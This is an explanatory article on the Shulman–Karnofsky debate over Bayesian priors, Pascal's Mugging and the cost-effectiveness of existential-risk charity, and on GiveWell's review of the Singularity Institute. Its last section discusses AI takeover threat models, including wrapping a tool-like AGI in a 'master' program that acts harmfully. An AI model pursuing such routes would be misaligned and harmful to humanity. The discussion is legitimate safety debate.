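# Carl Shulman's exchanges with Holden Karnofsky on expected value and the Singularity Institute

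## The two men, their organisations and Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment

In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman disagreed publicly, largely in blog posts and the comments under them, about how far a donor should trust a rough calculation that a charity does an enormous amount of good. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends a few of them to donors. Shulman was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that worked on the risks from AI more capable than humans and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The question mattered a good deal to the Institute because, if its work had even a slight chance of preventing human extinction, one could multiply that chance by the number of people who might ever live and get an estimated benefit far larger than any malaria charity's.

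GiveWell dates from 2007, and its staff had learned to expect little of unfamiliar charities. GiveWell's *A conflict of Bayesian priors?* describes their default assumption that a charity working in international aid or US equality of opportunity falls far short of its promises to donors and very likely accomplishes little. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its 2011 strategic plan gave its purpose as making sure that advanced machine intelligence benefits society. Shulman's biography at World Transformed records that he had a philosophy degree from Harvard, had attended law school at New York University, and had worked for a hedge fund and a law firm. In early 2011 he and a colleague, Anna Salamon, were trying to place the Institute's ideas in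 academic publications, according to interview notes on Open Philanthropy's site (2011).

Karnofsky published his general argument in August 2011 and a sequel in November, and Shulman posted two critical comments under the sequel within days. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. The Institute's staff replied over the next two months, and Shulman contributed to the reply on "Tool AI", Karnofsky's term for an AI that calculates and displays options but does not carry them out. Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* shows that by August 2013 both men were taking part in a long conversation about the indirect effects of charity.

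### Beer ratings and priors

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of five lives. The calculation is easy, but in charity the probability and the number of lives are usually guesses.

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky gave the everyday example of choosing between two restaurants, one with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars on the ratings site Yelp and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly pick the second, because three 5-star reviews might be luck. A diner also knows, before reading any reviews, that most restaurants are fairly ordinary. This knowledge is the prior, meaning the probabilities one gives to different levels of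 quality before seeing a particular estimate. The review average is the estimate, and the estimate error is the spread of the true quality around it, which is wide for three reviews and narrow for 200.

Yelp did not disclose how it handled such cases, but the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate did:

weighted rating = (v/(v + m)) × R + (m/(v + m)) × C

Here R is a beer's average review, v the number of reviews, C the average across the site (3.66 at the time) and m a constant that BeerAdvocate had set at 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten imaginary reviews of 3.66. Under the same formula, the new restaurant's 5 stars become 3.97 and the established one scores 4.70, so their order reverses.

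Karnofsky thought the approach reasonable but hard to apply to charities. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing 10 over 1 or 100, and Karnofsky recalled that when the site lowered the number, obscure beers with a few high ratings overtook the famous ones. The average beer rating is at least known, but it is unclear whether a deworming charity should be compared with the average deworming charity, health charity or charity of any kind, and nobody knows any of these averages.

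### The reasoning Karnofsky opposed

Karnofsky called the practice of ranking options by a calculated estimate alone, whatever its reliability, "explicit expected value", or EEV. A typical EEV argument begins with an estimate that each dollar spent on a programme does an amount of good V. The proponent concedes that V comes from multiplying several shaky figures together, but argues that it is as likely to be too low as too high, and so treats it as the expected value. The proponent answers doubts about the particular charity in a similar way, arguing that even if it wastes 75% of its money, 0.25V is still excellent.

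One of Karnofsky's examples came from Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate to highly effective charities. In 2010 Crouch had argued that Deworm the World deserved a recommendation even if the 26% of its spending that went to advocacy and similar work achieved nothing. A standard estimate put deworming at $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year, a unit that combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Dividing by 0.74 raised the cost only to $4.60, still better than most alternatives. Karnofsky had also met many people who thought charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would put them ahead.

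Karnofsky first objected to EEV on intuitive grounds. If you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, EEV would seem to favour letting the child drown. Donors who followed EEV would give charities a reason to announce a high-value programme and then hide the details, because disclosure could only lower the estimate. They would also have no reason to check their favourite ideas. If weather control had the highest estimated value, a costly inquiry into whether it works at all would look like a waste of money. This last objection is the weakest, because someone who calculates expected values can also calculate the value of finding out more, which tends to be high when the stakes are large and the evidence is thin. Karnofsky trusted these intuitions more than the mathematics he went on to present, and wrote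 that he would probably keep objecting to EEV even if the mathematics turned out to be flawed.

### The model

The mathematics was the work of Dario Amodei, then a young physicist and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, whom GiveWell had asked to write up the proper form of the adjustment. Let v be the true value of a donation, in units where 0 is an average use of the money and 1 is one standard deviation better than average. The prior over v is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate arrives at X, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. By Bayes's rule, the probability of any particular v after seeing the estimate is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting an estimate of X if that v were the truth:

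exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(X − v)²/(2s²))

This product is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where v = (X − v)/s², and solving for v gives

adjusted value = X/(1 + s²)

With any other normal prior, the result is still an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. A prior of a different shape would need a different formula. In the normal case, the variance of the result, here s²/(1 + s²), is smaller than that of either the prior or the estimate.

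If an estimate is X = 10 and s = 0.5, the adjusted value is 10/1.25 = 8, so a donor can take the estimate almost literally. If s = 1, which makes the estimate as uncertain as the prior, the adjusted value is 5. If s = 10, it is 10/101, or about 0.1, and the donor can almost ignore the estimate. All three estimates are unbiased in the ordinary sense that the error is as likely to be positive as negative. They still need adjusting because, under the prior, values near 10 are much rarer than values near 0. An estimate of 10 therefore comes more often from an average charity whose estimate was too high than from an outstanding charity whose estimate was too low. In a related effect, the optimizer's curse, someone who picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) treats Karnofsky's post as a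 proposed remedy for the curse, although he did not mention it directly.

Yudkowsky disliked the charts that went with these numbers. In a comment on the Less Wrong copy of *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, he objected that the prior and the evidence in them could not both be right. If a value of 10 practically never occurs under your prior, and a good measurement then comes out at 10, he argued, you should conclude that you have misunderstood something rather than split the difference. He has a point about the precise estimates, because with s = 1 a reading of 10 is about seven standard deviations from what the model predicts. But Karnofsky's case against EEV rests on the rough estimates, and with s = 10 the same reading is only about one standard deviation out, which is unsurprising.

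### Pascal's Mugging

The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation, and even the far smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by almost any probability a sane person would give the threat still yields an astronomical expected loss. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) uses smaller numbers. The mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one, and Pascal puts the odds that the mugger can and will magically keep this promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

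Karnofsky's way out was to ask how good the estimate is. Suppose the mugger's demand comes with a claimed value of X, but the claim is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. Then the error has a standard deviation of about X, and putting s = X into the formula gives

adjusted value = X/(1 + X²)

which for large X is just under 1/X. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, a claim of 100 about 0.01. The bigger the threat, the less it should move you. This matched Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person unless you pay $10 ought to carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and that one more than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

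A cautious user of EEV who allowed a 99.99% chance that the whole claim was worthless would multiply X by 0.0001 and feel very conservative. For a claim of a million units, this leaves 100 units, while the formula leaves one millionth of a unit. A fixed discount, however harsh, removes the same proportion of any claim, so a mugger can always beat it by naming a larger number. Karnofsky objected for the same reason to donors who multiplied optimistic estimates by 10% or 20% and thought that was enough.

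The result depends heavily on setting s equal to X. Had the error stayed fixed while the claim grew, the adjusted value would have risen with the claim, and the mugger's argument would have worked again. Toby Ord, a philosopher and the founder of Giving What We Can, also denied that a normal or log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell curve) fits the mugger's case. Karnofsky replied that it was a more reasonable approximation than Ord supposed and that most of his argument did not depend on it. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) later clarified that he wanted to be someone who would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, for astronomically large N, but would still refuse $1 to a person on the street claiming to save N lives with it. On this account, acting on tiny probabilities is acceptable if the reasons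 behind them are solid.

### Evidence from several angles

In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, the November 2011 sequel, Karnofsky applied the same curve to ordinary charities. With s = X, the adjusted value rises to 0.5 at X = 1 and then falls, so estimates of 0.5 and 2 both adjust to 0.4. If all you have is one back-of-the-envelope calculation, then, no result should convince you that a charity is more than half a standard deviation better than average.

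He then supposed that K people independently make equally rough estimates and all arrive at X. Averaging their estimates divides the error by √K, so s becomes X/√K and the adjusted value becomes X/(1 + X²/K). The peak moves to X = √K and its height rises to √K/2.

| Independent estimates (K) | Estimate at which the peak occurs | Adjusted value at the peak | Adjusted value of an estimate of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
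| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Under Karnofsky's adjustment, a charity with a single estimate of 10 has an adjusted value of 0.1. Raising the estimate to 100 lowers that value to 0.01, while adding 24 more independent estimates of 10 raises it to about 2. Karnofsky concluded that where information is poor, donors do better to look for more independent support than for a higher estimate, and that the size of the estimate becomes the main consideration only once there is plenty of support.

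Karnofsky acknowledged that real estimates are seldom independent, because the people who calculate cost-effectiveness tend to use the same background data and make the same simplifications. By "angles" he meant something more like investigative journalism, asking awkward questions about a charity's story and looking for places where it might not match the facts. He gave an example in the discussion under GiveWell's August post, where he compared bednets with deworming. Several randomised trials and several national campaigns had all found that nets work, with similar results, and deaths are concrete events that governments tend to count. For the health benefits of deworming, he knew of only one randomised study that tried to allow for effects on untreated people. It covered 75 schools in one part of Kenya, and the symptoms of worm infection were hard to see without statistics. Each of these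 points is relevant to s, but he could not imagine a sensible way to quantify any of them. GiveWell had for some time followed a similar but cruder rule, preferring charities above a certain level of cost-effectiveness and ignoring differences beyond it.

Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. With s = X/2, the curve keeps its shape but peaks at 1, when X = 2. With s = √X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X), which keeps rising towards 1, so a larger claim would always count for slightly more. Karnofsky argued in defence that in back-of-the-envelope work the chance that the right answer is zero stays about the same however large the estimate, which requires an error proportional to X. That seems fair for a mugger's claim, but less obvious for a calculation in which one well-understood quantity, such as the number of people a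 disaster would kill, happens to be very large.

### What the argument was aimed at

Many readers agreed with the adjustment and wondered who was supposed to disagree. Ord wrote that Karnofsky had conflated the strategy of choosing the option with the highest expected value, which is not very controversial, with the question of how to calculate expected values, where using raw figures is plainly a mistake. He pointed out that anyone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next, and that Giving What We Can had informally marked down its estimates in this way since before its launch in 2009. A Less Wrong reader, Bongo, made the same distinction and would have been less sceptical at first if the post had opened with it. Karnofsky accepted this reading and did not object to maximising expected value as an aim.

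He was less sure that Giving What We Can agreed with the rest. Crouch had written elsewhere that uncertainty counts against a programme only if the donor is risk-averse or the uncertainty is skewed towards the programme being worse than estimated. In Amodei's model this is false, because even a symmetrical error lowers the value of an above-average estimate for a donor who is indifferent to risk. Ord answered that his group quoted unadjusted figures because it had no others, and that people dislike adjusted figures because they depend on somebody's prior.

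Amodei thought that Ord's distinction left out Karnofsky's actual position, which was that expected value may be the correct goal in the abstract, but explicit calculations of it usually mislead in practice. The quantities are too hard to compute, and rules of thumb tend to do better. Similarly, one could in principle explain the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, but anyone who tried would get a bad explanation. The benefits of promoting the rule of law in a country, for example, run through the habits and decisions of millions of people, so "social stability is really good" may be a better guide than any estimate made by multiplying guesses. Amodei conceded that this objection is practical but insisted that it is still very general, since the way a person approximates expected value can change the answer as much as their attitude to risk does.

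Jonah Sinick, another commenter, was only partly persuaded. He saw no workable approach without explicit calculation, because the true values of charitable projects plausibly differ by many orders of magnitude and unaided intuition is poor at noticing that one thing is a thousand times larger than another. This is a serious difficulty for Amodei's view. Amodei replied that effective people have a good "horse sense" for large and small effects, which is more an observation than an argument. He and Karnofsky agreed that the formula was most useful for showing why raw estimates mislead, and neither expected GiveWell to run its charities through it. GiveWell has since moved some way towards doing so. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes sceptical adjustments to key inputs, such as the measured effects of vitamin A supplements, to bring them closer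 to what its staff find plausible.

Karnofsky said he could not usefully state his prior. He believed that his mind drew it from more experience than he could list, and that writing down only the part he could justify would make it worse, though he admitted that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one likes. David Barry, a reader with no tie to either group, showed how much the results depend on the prior. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the best 5% of charities of its kind. If the middle 95% of those charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only one, the figure is about $260. Barry noticed a few days later that he had forgotten to adjust the $100 itself, but his numbers still show how much two donors' estimates can differ if they disagree about the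 width of the prior. Shulman's comments in November were about the shape of the prior.

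## Shulman's objections: how common very effective charities are, and what follows for existential risk

Shulman agreed with Karnofsky that a donor should combine an estimate with a prior. He objected to the bell-curve priors in Karnofsky's examples because they give almost no probability to a charity being far better than the rest. In his first comment under GiveWell's November post, on 10 November 2011, he pointed to charitable work that had already done far more good than such a curve allows. In his second, two days later, he discussed what the curve implies about the future of humanity.

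### The argument from history

Shulman's first example was vaccination. Experiments and government statistics suggest that vaccinating people in developing countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending on saving lives in rich countries. If charities' effectiveness were normally distributed, though, only about one charity in 30,000 would be more than four standard deviations above the average, and only about one in 780 billion more than seven.

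On a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 90th-percentile charity is at 1.28. A charity ten times as good would be at 12.8, and the probability of one at least that good is about 10⁻³⁷. For a charity 100 times as good, the probability is about 10⁻³⁵⁶⁹. These figures assume that zero on the scale means no good at all. If the average donation does some good, as Karnofsky's scale allows, then a charity ten times as good as the 90th percentile is even further from the average, and so even less likely.

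Evidence cannot overcome odds like these. Even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that fraud or a systematic mistake would produce convincing data for a charity ten times as good as the 90th percentile, fraud or error would still be about 10²⁸ times likelier than the charity being that good. Shulman wrote that someone with this prior could not believe, even with hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or Norman Borlaug's crop research for the Green Revolution had done much more good than typical charity. He thought such denial unreasonable and expected Karnofsky to agree. Under this prior there would also be little point in GiveWell, because donors could do almost as well by spreading their money widely.

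Karnofsky replied that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved, that he had used one to keep the illustration simple, and that a log-normal prior seemed "quite defensible". Suppose the log-normal prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so that a charity one standard deviation above the median is ten times as good. Then about 2% of charities are at least 100 times as good as the median, and about one in 2,000 is at least 100 times as good as the 90th percentile. The switch therefore makes vaccination rare but entirely believable. *Effectiveness*, a post on Jeff Kaufman's blog, gives a reason to expect a log-normal distribution. A charity's results depend on a chain of causes whose effects multiply together, and multiplying many uncertain quantities tends to produce that distribution. The post also warns that the available data are poor.

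Ord still objected to a log-normal prior because it cannot represent charities that do harm, and because he thought its upper tail too thin to account for smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution. On the numbers above, whether the tail is too thin depends on how wide one makes the curve. Shulman accepted that a log-normal prior penalises the historical successes less severely than a normal one, so his first comment is decisive only against the normal prior.

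### The Charity Doomsday Argument

The second comment was about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. If you measure charities by lives saved or happy years of life, and count people who will live later as much as people alive now, then preventing extinction saves everyone who would have come afterwards. The benefit grows with the expected future population. That population could be enormous if humanity one day harnesses much of the Sun's energy or settles other stars. From this Shulman built what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument":

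1. If humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving to build a lasting advanced civilisation, some charitable projects are immensely cost-effective.
2. Under a normal or log-normal prior, it is almost certain that no charitable project is immensely cost-effective.
3. Therefore humanity will almost certainly die out early, stagnate or have some other cramped future.

His evidence for the first premise was the search for asteroids. Astronomers had spent a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades to track 90% of those as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs and check them for future impacts. Steven Kaas roughly estimated the benefit in a 2013 essay that the Institute funded. Such an impact happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is one in a million. Removing that risk would save, on average, 10,000 of the people now alive and a millionth of all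 future people. At a cost of about $100 million, every $10,000 would save one present life and one ten-billionth of all future people.

If 10²⁰ people will live in the future, a number chosen only for illustration, then spending $10,000 on the asteroid search saves an expected 10 billion of them. An aid charity that saves a life for $1,000 would save ten people with the same money. Kaas's figures somewhat overstate the value of the search, because finding an asteroid helps only if someone can then deflect it. But even dividing the estimate by 1,000 would leave the search a million times as effective as the aid charity.

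A log-normal prior assigns almost no probability to ratios this large. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the probability of a charity being 10³⁰ times as good as the median is about 10⁻¹⁹⁷. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, it is still only about 10⁻²³. Shulman thought it absurd that anyone could predict humanity's doom from an intuition about charities alone. He imagined living to see spacecraft settle the galaxy, with a detailed history, working blueprints and visitors from other stars as evidence. Someone who held the prior would have to conclude that they had gone mad or that a conspiracy had faked the evidence. Shulman believed that he and Karnofsky would both eventually accept the evidence, which would mean that neither of them held such a prior.

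Karnofsky returned to the argument in 2013 and did not find it compelling. He thought a person could expect humanity to survive because the danger is small, or because something other than a donation to one of today's charities might reduce a large danger. Examples include many scattered actions, a project certain to find funding anyway, or a charity in the distant future. This is a reasonable answer to someone asking where to give now, but it is weaker as a defence of the prior. The asteroid search was a real project with a modest budget, and a prior over all charitable spending has to allow for it.

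### How quickly the tail falls

In November 2011 Karnofsky had also defended his scepticism without relying on any particular curve. He wrote that back-of-the-envelope calculations could have predicted enormous value for many actions in history, few of which had worked out. He also thought that philanthropy was efficient enough to make very large claims suspicious, and that he could learn something about some kinds of charity from what he had seen of others. His prior was therefore narrow enough for him to discount a claim such as "1% chance of saving the world".

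The track record is relevant evidence, but weaker than it looks. Kaas pointed out that if each project had a 10% chance of visible success, a few failures would be only moderate evidence against the estimates. Ten such projects would all fail about 35% of the time.

In December another reader, Ron Noble, challenged the model. Karnofsky said he considered the crucial question to be whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected, but had not proved, that his conclusions would hold if it does, whatever the exact shape of the prior, and that there would be "major strange and problematic implications" if it does not.

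The natural test is a power law, under which the probability of a value of at least x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. The exponent a sets how fast the tail falls. Power laws have fat tails, meaning they give extreme values much more probability than a normal distribution does. For each prior, the table gives the probability of finding a charity at least a given number of times as good as the one at the 90th percentile.

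| Times as good as the 90th percentile | Normal | Log-normal, standard deviation of one order of magnitude | Power law, a = 1.5 | Power law, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³⁷ | 1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 100 | 10⁻³⁵⁶⁹ | 0.05% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10³⁰ | practically zero | 10⁻²¹⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Neither Karnofsky nor Shulman worked the adjustment through for a power law, but it is not hard to do. Let the true value v be at least 1, and keep Karnofsky's assumption that an estimate of X has a standard error of X. The probability of v after seeing the estimate is then proportional to

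v⁻ᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−(X − v)²/(2X²))

The second factor is about 0.61 when v is tiny compared with X, and 1 when v equals X. It is therefore only about 1.65 times as large for the claimed value as for an ordinary one, however large the estimate is. The result depends almost entirely on how much the prior's tail contributes to the average.

With a = 1.5, the average under the prior is 3, and the adjusted value is also about 3 whether the estimate is 100 or a million. With a = 0.5, an estimate of 100 adjusts to about 19, one of 10,000 to about 206, and one of a million to about 2,080. The adjusted value grows roughly with the square root of the claim, so a mugger could again win by naming a larger number. The dividing line is at a = 1, as Karnofsky had guessed. Below 1, the prior also has an infinite average, so a donor who knew nothing about a charity would expect infinite good from it.

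Shulman thought fat tails were hard to avoid. If a prior favours simpler descriptions of the world, universes with vast payoffs are not much less probable than universes with small ones, because describing the vast payoffs takes few extra words. He wrote that assuming a thin tail without further justification amounted to assuming Pascal's Mugging away. Karnofsky replied that they disagreed about key properties of the right prior and that neither of them had specified one.

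Data on existing charities do not settle this. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* tested its method on simulated data with an exponent of 1.1, barely on Karnofsky's side of the threshold. It calls for more data on the outer tail, to show whether a power law or a log-normal curve fits better, and for estimates for causes other than global health. Even a curve that fit health programmes perfectly might not describe attempts to prevent extinction.

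### Whether the error really grows with the estimate

Noble found Karnofsky's assumption about error extremely unrealistic, because it means the better a charity looks, the more likely you must think it is to be the worst ever. Karnofsky answered that this follows only on an ordinary scale, not a logarithmic one. He also said the curves matched his own reactions. If he had calculated that bednets save a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake at once.

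On a logarithmic scale the assumption becomes more demanding, because an estimate of 10¹⁰ times the median must be uncertain by ten orders of magnitude in each direction. With the log-normal prior from before, that estimate adjusts to about 17 times the median, while an estimate of 1,000 times, uncertain by three orders of magnitude, adjusts to about 22. So Karnofsky was right that his picture survives the change of prior. But if both estimates are uncertain by two orders of magnitude, the larger one stays well ahead, adjusting to about 830 times the median compared with about 33 for the smaller one.

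Which of these is fair depends on why the estimate is large. The asteroid estimate is huge mainly because so many people may live in the future, which does not make the telescopes less likely to work. An estimate for research on advanced AI also depends on whether the research helps at all. Karnofsky's assumption is more plausible there, because a larger future population does not reduce that doubt.

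### "Even a tiny chance"

Shulman later corrected an exaggerated account of his first comment. In a Less Wrong discussion linked to MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011), another commenter credited him with showing that GiveWell would have argued against eradicating smallpox. Shulman replied, no earlier than 27 December 2011, that he had not said this. He had meant that the example priors were too narrow even for Karnofsky. He worried that readers would remember the false examples and forget the disclaimers, especially because the examples accompanied a sound point about combining priors with evidence.

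Shulman also thought Karnofsky's actual intuitions were too conservative, because Karnofsky gave too low a probability to large-scale space settlement and too much weight to a feeling of absurdity. In Shulman's view, the case against existential risk charities rested mainly on these intuitions, and a reader could accept Bayes's rule without sharing them.

In his essay, Kaas quoted a talk in which Anna Salamon estimated that research on AI risk saves eight expected lives per dollar, counting only people already alive. Such research would be a better choice than an aid charity that saves a life for $1,000, unless the estimate had less than about a one in 10,000 chance of being right. Kaas also tried a power law with an exponent of 1.5, starting at ten lives per million dollars. It gives a prior probability of one in 1,000 that a charity saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one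 in a million that it saves at least 100,000. He did not find the second figure alarming, because most of any million charities are not trying to save as many lives as possible, so a donor can rule them out quickly.

Karnofsky answered that he had never thought Bayesian adjustment defeats the case for existential risk charity. He was objecting to the claim that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction is reason enough to donate, which he believed many readers accepted. Yudkowsky asked who they were, since he rejected the claim himself and thought that some ways of reducing existential risk had at least a medium probability of working. Kaas conceded that people had sometimes argued this way but denied that the Institute did. He wrote that one dollar has only a minute chance of changing the outcome, but that the same is true of a dollar given to medical research or a political campaign.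 By this point both sides wanted a charity to make a strong case that its work would help, but they disagreed about how strong the case had to be.

Karnofsky also denied that a tiny prior settles the question. If someone promises to pick a random whole number up to 10¹⁰⁰, any particular number has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, yet you believe the result as soon as you hear it. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because a mistaken report could name any of the 10¹⁰⁰ numbers and is no more likely to name the one you hear than any other. Mistakes and frauds about charities, however, tend to produce impressive figures, so Shulman's sceptic could always explain such a figure as a mistake or fraud.

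Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had discussed these issues with Karnofsky, suggested a better way to read him. The prior should cover all the good an action does, including its "ripple effects" on economic development and the distant future. If humanity has a great future, saving a child from malaria also affects it slightly, so the gap between aid and targeted work on existential risk shrinks. The Charity Doomsday Argument then fails, because a prior that limits how much better one charity can be than another doesn't limit how good they all are. Karnofsky took up this point in his reply, and Shulman had made a similar one in the fundraiser discussion. Shulman wrote that if vaccinating children improves humanity's prospects at all, it might be a billionth as cost-effective as focused work on existential risk, but probably not 10²⁰ times less cost-effective. A factor of a billion is still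 very large, so the point defends Karnofsky's framework against the objection without making aid the better choice.

Beckstead also suggested defining the prior over the good that people could reasonably have expected at the time. A few spectacular successes would then prove little, just as a few shares that rose sharply do not show that investors could have picked them in advance. This weakens the example of the Green Revolution, but it weakens the example of vaccination much less, because donors can still fund vaccination with good evidence of what it achieves.

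### GiveWell's estimates now

GiveWell has avoided choosing a single prior for all charities. In a December 2023 account of its methods, it explains that its staff find it easier to judge the plausibility of a single input, such as the effect of deworming on adult income, than that of a final cost-effectiveness figure. They cut the deworming effect by 87% because no other study has replicated it and it looks too large given the modest effects on schooling. They take the measured effect of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value because several consistent trials support it. They do not express these priors as mathematical distributions, and they admit that they cannot check most of the adjustments against the true values.

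Noah Haber, a winner of a contest for criticism of GiveWell, had proposed giving each input a range, simulating the results many times and ranking programmes by a low figure such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined to rank them this way because it had already marked down the inputs and would be correcting for the same doubt twice, but it agreed to publish ranges more regularly. Its best guess for a bednet campaign in Uganda was 18 times the value of giving people cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th of 27. These simulations cannot show whether the model has the wrong structure, so staff also consult experts and look at a programme's track record. They had not yet settled how much weight to give these other considerations.

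## GiveWell's assessment of the Singularity Institute and the dispute over Tool AI

Karnofsky had been following the Singularity Institute for more than a year when he and Shulman argued about priors in November 2011. In June 2010, GiveWell wrote on its blog that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and worth serious discussion, but that it did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010).

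### The 2011 interview

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's visiting fellows programme. According to Karnofsky's published notes, the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. It had no immediate plans for more money. It hoped eventually to assemble a team to build a "Friendly AI", its term for a very powerful AI whose goals fit human values. The team might cost several million dollars a year.

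Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that building a Friendly one first would do astronomical good, but he doubted that the Singularity Institute's team could help. He saw few achievements that would impress an outsider, and suggested that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to develop and sell something harmless, such as translation software. Murray's side worried that publishing general knowledge about building AI would hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. Both sides rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation.

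Louie Helm, who worked for the Institute, later said it was a lie to call this an interview with the Institute. He said Karnofsky had picked Murray himself, and that Murray knew nothing about the organisation's funding needs. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, whom to meet, and that Vassar had sent him to Murray. Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had also corrected the notes before he published them. Helm admitted he had not known this. Shulman told Karnofsky he had found the description fair even without the explanation.

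### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

Murray had mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had looked for a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas, failed to find one and become a donor. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his own mind. Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011) covers a call in May, which Amodei joined, and six weeks of emails. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared working on the problem to looking for a cure for one's own terminal illness. Karnofsky compared the Institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He expected people working with specialised AI programs to make that research obsolete before anyone built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that outdoes humans in every area.

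Karnofsky imagined that an AGI, if one did arrive suddenly, would be something like Google Maps. He wrote out a short program that goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcomes by what the user wants and reports the best action. Tallinn worried most about the prediction step, because it hid all the difficult work. He also pointed out that someone could easily turn the system into something else. A trivial "master" program could repeatedly query it for the data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send the data.

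Karnofsky agreed that his imagined system would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because its owner could use it to take over the world. He thought a greedy owner would not trust research on Friendliness and a well-meaning one would not need it. He also doubted that the system could necessarily improve itself. Its designers would probably have copied the human method of prediction onto better hardware, and evolution had refined that method through millions of years of trial and error. Tallinn replied that human reasoning is a recent product of evolution, which worked with poor materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thinking. Karnofsky conceded that there was a substantial chance of self-improvement.

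In his final summary, Tallinn said he thought Karnofsky had to be at least 99% confident that the first AGI would resemble Google Maps, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to make an AGI of another kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said that Tallinn's summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. According to the Less Wrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky attributed their disagreement to philosophy and to guesses about how people would use AI, rather than to computer science.

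### The three objections of May 2012

By then GiveWell had set up GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of charity, and readers kept asking about the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the Institute.

Karnofsky first objected that even an AGI designed to be Friendly would be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the Institute had an apparently airtight argument that its AGI's utility function, the score the AGI acts to maximize, was safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Even then, he would put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The designers might have encoded their values wrongly, or encoded them correctly without foreseeing where they led. The AGI might also have a flawed picture of the world that nobody noticed until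 it had made large changes. He quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers still find holes in systems with proofs of security. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

His second objection was that the Institute ignored the possibility of building tools instead of agents. His third was that its scenario required too many specific things to happen. He suggested that specialised programs might change the world beyond recognition before AGI arrived, or that safety might come as part of making the AI work. He gave the example of Apple's assistant Siri, whose programmers could judge its intelligence only by how helpful it was. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

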